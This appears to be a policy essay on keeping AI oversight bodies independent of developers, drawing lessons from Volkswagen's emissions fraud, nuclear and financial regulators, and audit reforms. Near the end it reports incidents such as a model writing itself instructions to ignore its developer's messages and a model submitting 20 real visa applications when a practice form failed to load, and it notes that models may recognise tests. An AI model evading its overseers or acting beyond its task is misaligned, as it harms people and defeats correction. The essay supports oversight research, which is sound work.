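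Nobody involved in the study had suspected Volkswagen. The council had hoped to show Europeans that diesel cars could meet strict American limits. The researchers found the fraud because they measured the cars in conditions the company had not prepared for. A tester who trusted the manufacturer completely would have got the same readings, which gives this kind of testing a considerable advantage over safeguards that depend on changing officials' attitudes.

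But the road tests didn't end the fraud by themselves. Volkswagen spent more than a year giving regulators technical excuses and recalled cars for a repair that solved little. It confessed in September 2015, after American regulators threatened not to approve its next diesel models. A body such as AISI could discover a similar discrepancy in an AI model, but it could not threaten to withhold approval from the developer's next model.

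The European Union began requiring road tests for new types of car in 2017. At first, governments allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. Later measurements of passing traffic showed that diesel cars approved under the new rules emitted much less nitrogen oxide than earlier ones. Manufacturers also faced fines, lawsuits and public anger in those years, so the reduction can't be attributed to the tests alone.

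The university researchers could get the cars without Volkswagen's permission. Outsiders can likewise test an AI model once it is on sale, but to test it before release they need either a legal right of access or the developer's consent.

### Dissenting staff and paid opponents

An agency can also make it easier for staff to object. Since about 1980, NRC employees have been able to file a "differing professional opinion." A small panel that was not involved in the decision reviews the objection, and the employee can help choose one of its members. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal. The two FAA inspectors who disagreed with their superior over Southwest had no process as dependable.

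Michael Peck, the former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that the owner had not shown that the plant could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults nearby, as its licence required, and that the plant should shut down until the owner did. The panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in 2014. His case doesn't show whether the procedure works, because a fair panel could have rejected his argument on its merits.

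Evaluating the procedure would require following the objections over many years to see how often the dissenters were right, and finding out how many employees kept quiet because they feared for their careers. No such study seems to exist. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that supports new reactors, made differing professional opinions one of the five themes of its proposals for improving the NRC. Another theme, faster decisions, could conflict with this one because each formal objection takes experts away from other work.

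Kwak recommends that agencies instead appoint official devil's advocates. But in experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001), groups thought of more original arguments when they faced someone who truly disagreed than when they faced someone assigned to disagree. A manager who wants a developer's evidence questioned may do better to protect a colleague who already doubts it.

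McDonnell and Schwarcz (2011), in *Regulatory Contrarians*, propose a more permanent safeguard, a "contrarian" with privileged access to an agency but enough independence in budget, staff or priorities to criticise it. The contrarian's job is to report on the agency's failings. They found four types in financial regulation: ombudsmen, consumer representatives, investigators and researchers. They claim only that contrarians can "modestly" reduce the risk that regulators fail to adapt to new dangers.

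The inspectors general who uncovered the Southwest case and the NRC's drop-in meeting are contrarians of the investigative type. Both cases show that such an office can uncover information an agency would rather not publish. But inspectors general usually investigate after somebody complains, and both reports came after the decisions in question. The FAA also refused one of the inspector general's main recommendations, to rotate its supervising inspectors, because a contrarian can only try to persuade an agency and has no power to compel it.

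Another safeguard is to pay someone to argue against the company. Most American states fund an office that represents consumers when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. The office's lawyers and economists can demand the company's data, question its witnesses and appeal against the decision. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller (2014) compared states and found that regulators allowed electricity companies lower returns where such an office existed. States that create these offices may differ in other ways, such as having angrier voters, so the offices may not explain the whole difference in returns.

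California uses private groups for a similar purpose in insurance. A law that voters passed in 1988 lets a group recover its costs if it makes a substantial contribution to a hearing on insurance prices. Insurers ultimately pay those costs. One organisation, Consumer Watchdog, has collected most of the money. It has gained expertise that an occasional participant would lack, but it now has a financial interest in the hearings. Insurers complain that its challenges cause delay.

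These offices and groups come close to the third party that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted in enforcement. Their task is easier than an AI advocate's would be, because everyone can see electricity prices and agree that consumers want them lower. An advocate who questioned a developer's safety claims would need access to confidential results and staff who could test models. She would also have to decide whose interests to represent, since some people want safer models and others want new ones sooner.

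### Ranking the safeguards

The safeguards below are ranked by the strength of the evidence for their benefits. A low rank often means that nobody has studied the safeguard, so some low-ranked rules could work well.

| Safeguard | Evidence that it works | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors assigned at random, paid centrally and rechecked | Strong: a randomised experiment in Gujarat | Needs a central fund and independent rechecks |
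| Independent tests in ordinary use | Fairly strong: exposed Volkswagen, and emissions fell after Europe adopted road tests | Testers need the product; regulators need power to act on the result |
| Funded consumer advocates | Moderate: lower returns for electricity companies in states that have them | Delay; advocates gain interests of their own |
| Rotation of audit partners | Mixed: gains in China, losses in Litt and colleagues' study, little change in Gipper and colleagues' | Extra hours and lost knowledge |
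| Cooling-off rules | Indirect: officials accept lower pay to avoid them | May discourage recruits |
| Contrarians, including inspectors general | Individual cases only | Often act late and cannot compel change |
| Separate agencies for promotion and oversight | Weak: before-and-after reviews with mixed findings | Coordination; politicians can reverse it |
| Unannounced visits | Weak: no gain in Danish hospitals, apparently unevaluated for medical devices | Wasted visits |
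| Time limits for resident nuclear inspectors | Apparently never evaluated | Lost knowledge, moving costs and unfilled posts |
| Formal channels for dissenting staff | Apparently never evaluated for their effect on decisions | Experts' time; risk to dissenters' careers |
| Gift, recusal and meeting rules | Apparently never evaluated for their effect on inspections | Less contact and information; hard to enforce |

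## How an AI oversight body can test what developers show it

An AI oversight body could build several of these safeguards into its ordinary reviews. For example, a public institute might have no legal powers but have tested a developer's last four models. The developer says it will release a new one in 30 days, the period that Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported for voluntary testing in the United States. The developer invites officials to a briefing where its engineers will show the model refusing to help with cyberattacks.

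### Before the briefing

Before anyone watches the demonstration, the institute writes down a specific question, such as whether a competent programmer with eight hours and the public version can get working attack code in more than 2% of attempts. Almost any performance could count as a yes to a vague question like "Are the safeguards good?" The institute also writes down which answer would make it warn ministers. It leaves a dated copy with an outside auditor so that nobody can quietly lower the standard after a persuasive briefing.

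AISI already drafts its reports before it receives a model. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, likewise tells evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and what they are leaving out. The network's ten members include Britain, the United States and the EU.

The best evidence for declaring outcomes in advance comes from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large heart disease trials funded by an American health institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found that the treatment helped. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to declare their main outcome in advance, two did. Other research practices changed over the same period, so advance declaration may not explain the whole drop. This evidence is good but indirect, since nobody has run the comparison on AI tests.

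The institute then asks the developer for a list of every cybersecurity test it ran on the model, including any it abandoned, with the date, the version and the reason for stopping. Suppose a flawed model has a 20% chance of passing any one version of a test. A developer that tries ten versions has an 89% chance of getting at least one pass to show, if the results are independent. Officials who could also see nine failures would probably give that pass little weight.

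A developer may run thousands of automated checks a week, and a complete record of them would be more than the institute could review. The institute could limit its request to tests above a certain size on the subjects it has chosen.

The institute also needs a way to notice omissions. Records of how the developer used its computers, or interviews with staff, could reveal a large test that the list leaves out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes both among the things an auditor should be able to see. Without such access, the institute has to take the list on trust, though signing a false list exposes an executive to a risk that staying silent does not.

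Milgrom's and Dye's results give the list strong theoretical support, and the Grenfell inquiry recommended something similar for building products. No AI institute appears to have published a trial of the idea.

### Testing the version that people will use

The institute now tests the version the developer plans to release, using tests the developer has not seen. Road tests caught Volkswagen because the company had prepared its cars for different test conditions. According to the International Network's guide, secrecy also matters because a model may score higher on questions that were in its training data.

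Test questions are hard to keep secret if the model runs on the developer's own computers, where its staff could read them. The institute should treat any test it runs there as disclosed and hold others back. After the release, it can run the reserved tests through an ordinary paid account and compare the results with the earlier ones. A large difference would suggest that the developer had supplied a different version of the model or changed the filters around it, and the developer would have to explain which.

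Testers also have to decide how much effort to put into drawing out a model's abilities. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that a badly chosen prompt reveals little about what a model could do with a good one, so testers may need to adjust their prompts as they go. It asks them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The institute could add its own rule that testers decide how many hours they will work before they are shown the developer's figures, so that matching those figures does not become the goal.

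The case for independent testing is fairly strong for cars but weaker for AI, because a model may recognise a test even if its developer has never seen it. There is also no agreed international method yet for the test in this example. The Network's guide covers automated tests of what models can do, but not attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents or tests of how a model tends to behave. Those omitted areas are where officials would most need a standard to hold a developer to.

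### Deciding what the results mean

One official, the liaison, manages the relationship with the developer by arranging access, passing on questions and hearing complaints. Three testers judge the results and take no part in negotiations over the next model. AISI's advert for a red-team leader combined the two roles.

The evidence for having different staff manage the relationship with a developer and evaluate it is suggestive at best. The FAA inspector who let Southwest keep flying both managed the relationship and decided the case, and experiments have found that solving problems together makes people more cooperative. But no study seems to have compared agencies that separate the roles with agencies that don't. Testers who never speak to the developer's engineers will also misunderstand things, so they could still hold technical calls if they write down a provisional answer first and someone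 takes notes.

A colleague who has never dealt with the developer then reads the test records, with the company's name removed where possible, and writes her own verdict before seeing the testers'. Seeing theirs first might make her reluctant to disagree. Even the new supervisory team at Silicon Valley Bank hesitated to lower a rating it had inherited.

Of the steps that concern staff, this one has the strongest evidence. New restaurant inspectors in Florida reported more violations than returning ones, and Chinese auditors required more corrections when a colleague was about to take over their files. Neither study involved a second reader who never visited the premises, so the benefit for AI oversight could be smaller. The second reader may also misread a result that makes sense to someone who knows how the company trains its models. When the two verdicts differ, a senior official should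 decide and give reasons. If the verdicts differ mostly over one familiar developer, that would be some evidence that familiarity is affecting the institute's work.

The institute next sends its draft to the developer to check for errors. It records each change it makes in response, along with the original wording, the developer's argument and the name of the official who agreed to it. Developers have little reason to correct mistakes in their favour, so most changes will soften the report even if every one is justified, and counting them would prove nothing. Counting how many rested on evidence that the testers had checked would reveal more. If seven out of ten did and the other three rested on an engineer's assurance, the second reader could look again at those three.

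Only individual cases support this step, such as the American nuclear regulator's undocumented meeting with industry and the pressure on Segarra to change her finding before she submitted it. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend letting companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

Finally, the institute publishes its findings on a date it fixed at the start. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for as much transparency as possible by default. According to AISI's summary, the proposal still lets evaluators withhold dangerous details, such as biological or cyber test data and ways around a model's safeguards. The imagined institute could publicly report its questions, which version it tested, its main results and what the developer refused to provide, and send the rest to ministers.

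Publishing the report is unlikely to prevent favouritism by itself, since telling clients about a gift did little to protect them in the Munich experiment. Publication mainly helps outsiders notice what is missing. The report should also state when it stops being valid. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically once an assumption behind them no longer holds, because a change to a model or its software can make an accurate report misleading within days.

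### How much of this exists

The EU's AI Office comes closest to being able to run such a review without the developer's consent. It can demand documents and test models itself, or appoint independent experts to test them, including members of a scientific panel that the Commission selects. Panel members must be independent of AI providers and publicly declare their interests.

The panel can also send the Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level. This gives an expert who thinks officials have grown too comfortable with a company a way to raise the matter. But the Act does not require developers to get the Office's approval before releasing a general-purpose model, so an evaluation may start only after release. The Office's enforcement powers are only a few months old, so it is too early to tell how willingly it will use them.

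Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must normally bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models. However, the developer appoints the evaluators, and it can go without them if it searches and finds nobody qualified. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, describes its members as using third-party assessments "where appropriate". A developer that decides for itself when an assessment is appropriate can avoid the ones most likely to embarrass it.

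Evaluators have begun to set standards for themselves. METR, which is funded by donations, says it discloses any conflict of interest it cannot remove. Developers give it free use of their models, which is a financial benefit, but its dependence on developers for early access probably matters more.

Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for going further. They divide audits into four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the next level, which they propose as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues concede that the top two levels are not yet feasible, so for now even a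 very good audit leaves some room for a developer to mislead its auditors.

They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period when moving between industry and auditing, in either direction. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a friendly auditor, and a separate body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. These rules cover most of the weaknesses found in older industries. Several of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might carry out the audits, so they know the work well but would gain from more demand for it.

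How to pay evaluators remains unsettled. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that developers pay into a common fund, with the first money coming from the Frontier Model Forum's founding members. A pooled fund would stop one company from cutting off an evaluator that criticised it, but the companies could still shrink the fund together. The central fund in Gujarat also worked alongside random assignment and repeat measurements, not on its own.

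### Access against independence

Deeper access can be worth a somewhat closer relationship with the developer. In 2026, OpenAI gave outside testers deep access to its internal monitoring, and they found gaps in it.

Suppose a model has 100 serious faults. An institute on good terms with the developer gets full access and finds 80, while one that keeps its distance finds 50 and reports them all. If the friendly institute leaves out a quarter of what it finds, it still reports 60. It would report fewer faults than the distant institute only if it left out more than 30 of its 80 findings, or 37.5%.

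These figures are invented, and they make the friendly institute look too good in two ways. The faults it leaves out might be the worst ones, since a developer would argue about those most. Readers who believed it had reported everything would also trust the model too much. Still, the example suggests that officials should try to reduce what a friendly institute leaves out before they give up the access. The second reader and the record of changes are meant to do this.

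### An industry standards body

Some proposals would move the testing out of government. In the best known, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, calls for an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The new body's board would include independent technical experts, and industry would probably provide most of its funding.

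At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States. The body would consult developers when writing its early tests and later build its own secret tests. It would therefore depend on developers most at the start, when it would be setting the habits and standards that later staff inherit.

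The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this funding with that of the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which were paid by the companies that issued the securities they rated. The comparison is a little harsh, because those companies could switch agencies, while a developer would have only one standards body and could not leave it once review became compulsory. A more relevant danger is that a few large developers would supply most of the budget and could press to cut it.

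FINRA gives public representatives a majority on its board. The Council's experts warn that such members can acquire conflicts of interest over time, which gradually changes whose interests the board serves. They propose using only money from outside the industry to fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested", while developers pay for shared testing equipment. This seems sensible, because a company has less to gain from influencing a computer cluster than from influencing the standard it must meet.

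According to the Council, Bloomberg reported in July that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA. The compulsory stage would probably need an act of Congress. Axios reported that the executive order on testing that President Trump signed in June disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. His later pact with the companies goes in the other direction from the FINRA-based plan. Brookings' *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* argues that the pact leaves developers to define their own oversight.

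### Private regulators that compete

Others would license several private regulators and let companies choose between them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary version. A developer that joined would have to meet a higher standard of care, and in return would be protected from lawsuits over what customers did with its models. Ball argues that private bodies could adapt faster than a single government agency. The proposal needs its safeguards against a race to the bottom because the regulators would compete on cost as well as quality, and a developer could prefer the least demanding one.

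*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study how a government should pay private regulators that AI companies have to use. In the model, a regulator can spend money on good testing or save the money and catch nothing. Companies see which it has chosen, and some behave safely only if it has chosen good testing.

Bova and colleagues recommend that governments pay every regulator except those that missed something they should have caught. Suppose good testing costs a regulator 1 unit and the government offers 2. Under this scheme, a diligent regulator earns 1 and a careless one earns nothing. If the government paid every regulator alike, a careless one would keep 2 and a diligent one only 1, so regulators would profit from being careless. If it paid only for catching unsafe companies, a diligent regulator would deter companies from being unsafe, catch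 none and lose 1.

This works only if the government finds out what the regulators missed. Suppose, extending the example, that the government discovers a miss with probability *d*. A careless regulator can then expect to earn 2(1 − *d*), so diligence pays better only when *d* is above one half. Bova and colleagues accept that private regulators would need a vigilant public one behind them, so a government could not use this scheme to avoid building its own institute.

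The model also matches each company with a regulator, so it omits the danger most relevant here, which is that companies may reward lenient regulators with their business. Gujarat's polluting plants could reward lenient auditors in this way.

### Companies that report on themselves

OpenAI has begun to publish reports of its own models' misbehaviour under a voluntary scheme. It released six with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in one case an unreleased model wrote itself instructions in its working summaries to ignore messages from the developer.

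Any OpenAI employee can flag a case. Safety staff then decide whether it is ready to publish within six business days or needs a short investigation, which extends the deadline to 12. Complicated cases take longer, and legal or security concerns can delay the details. An employee who thinks OpenAI is wrong to withhold a case can appeal to senior leaders. All of these people work for the company, so outsiders learn about a case only if someone at OpenAI decides to publish it.

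The scheme does cover cases that the law would miss. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes OpenAI agents filling a disused wiki with posts, which fits none of the categories in the EU's code of practice. The code requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and other serious harm within 15, but the reports go to officials, not the public. California officials said that even the break-in at Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

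GovAI recommends compulsory reports of near misses and independent investigation of serious ones. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that shows why near misses matter. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over two periods. The State Department processed none of them, so a rule that counted only actual harm would not have covered the episode, though Anthropic reported it anyway. The White House task force has since put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for companies to report such incidents.

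| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by the EU's AI Office | The public | The Commission | The Commission |
| Auditing as Brundage and colleagues propose | Unsettled; they want alternatives to payment by the audited company | The company, within standard terms | The company; an accrediting body could also bar the auditor |
| Standards body as Hassabis proposes | Mostly industry | The body itself | Any developer can leave while review is voluntary; none could once it is compulsory |
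| Private regulators as Ball proposes | Presumably the developers | The developer, from an authorised list | The developer, by switching or leaving; the government, by withdrawing authorisation |
| Private regulators as Bova and colleagues model them | Companies and the government | The company, under the wider proposal | The company, by switching; the government, by withdrawing the licence |
| OpenAI's incident reporting | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |

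### What a tougher review could cost

Developers might respond to a tougher review by withdrawing access. Access can disappear quickly, as it did when AISI went 17 days without new models, though the American government seems to have caused that interruption. An institute could reduce the risk by agreeing on common demands with its counterparts in other countries. A developer would then gain less by shutting out the strictest institute, and its refusal would be public, though it could still shut out all of them.

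A legal right to test would largely remove this threat for any model sold in the country, but a company could still stay out of the market, or its own government could intervene. Some developers say they would accept such a right. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI has called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by the American centre, along with independent audits and whistleblower protection.

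Leaks are a harder problem. The Council on Foreign Relations expects a body with early access to every leading model to become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of an audit team should see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise records too sensitive to share. Someone other than the developer would need to check that tool, or it would become another demonstration that the developer controls. Legal powers could be used to punish leaks, but they would also bring more secrets into the institute, so on balance they might make the problem worse.

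Few experts have no ties to developers, but the testers can have worked in industry as long as they are not judging a recent employer. The second reader must have no ties to the developer under review, but could come from a rival, a university or another part of government. Public institutes can also attract good people. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing leading technical staff into government despite paying less than the companies do. A law could raise salaries or impose waiting periods, but it can't create more experts.

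The objection that rotation wastes knowledge is strong against moving every tester every few years, but much weaker against this review, in which a tester could follow one developer for a decade while the second reader changed each time. The medical device records give some reason to prefer this arrangement. Legal powers wouldn't resolve the problem, and a statute that set a short limit on how long a tester could stay with one developer could make the loss of knowledge worse.

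Critics might also fear that distrust would stop engineers from speaking candidly. Engineers who expect every remark to be logged may stop volunteering doubts, which can be more useful than any document. The institute can limit the damage by asking every developer the same questions, so that engineers need not take them as an accusation. It can also let staff speak to the liaison in confidence about a danger, but require a record whenever a developer wants a finding changed.

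GovAI suggests pilot schemes to protect companies that report problems early and frankly. The protection would have to be narrow, or a company could escape the penalty for a fault by confessing to it. Legal powers could compel a developer to hand over a test result and protect an employee who disclosed one, but they could not compel an engineer to mention a suspicion she had never written down.
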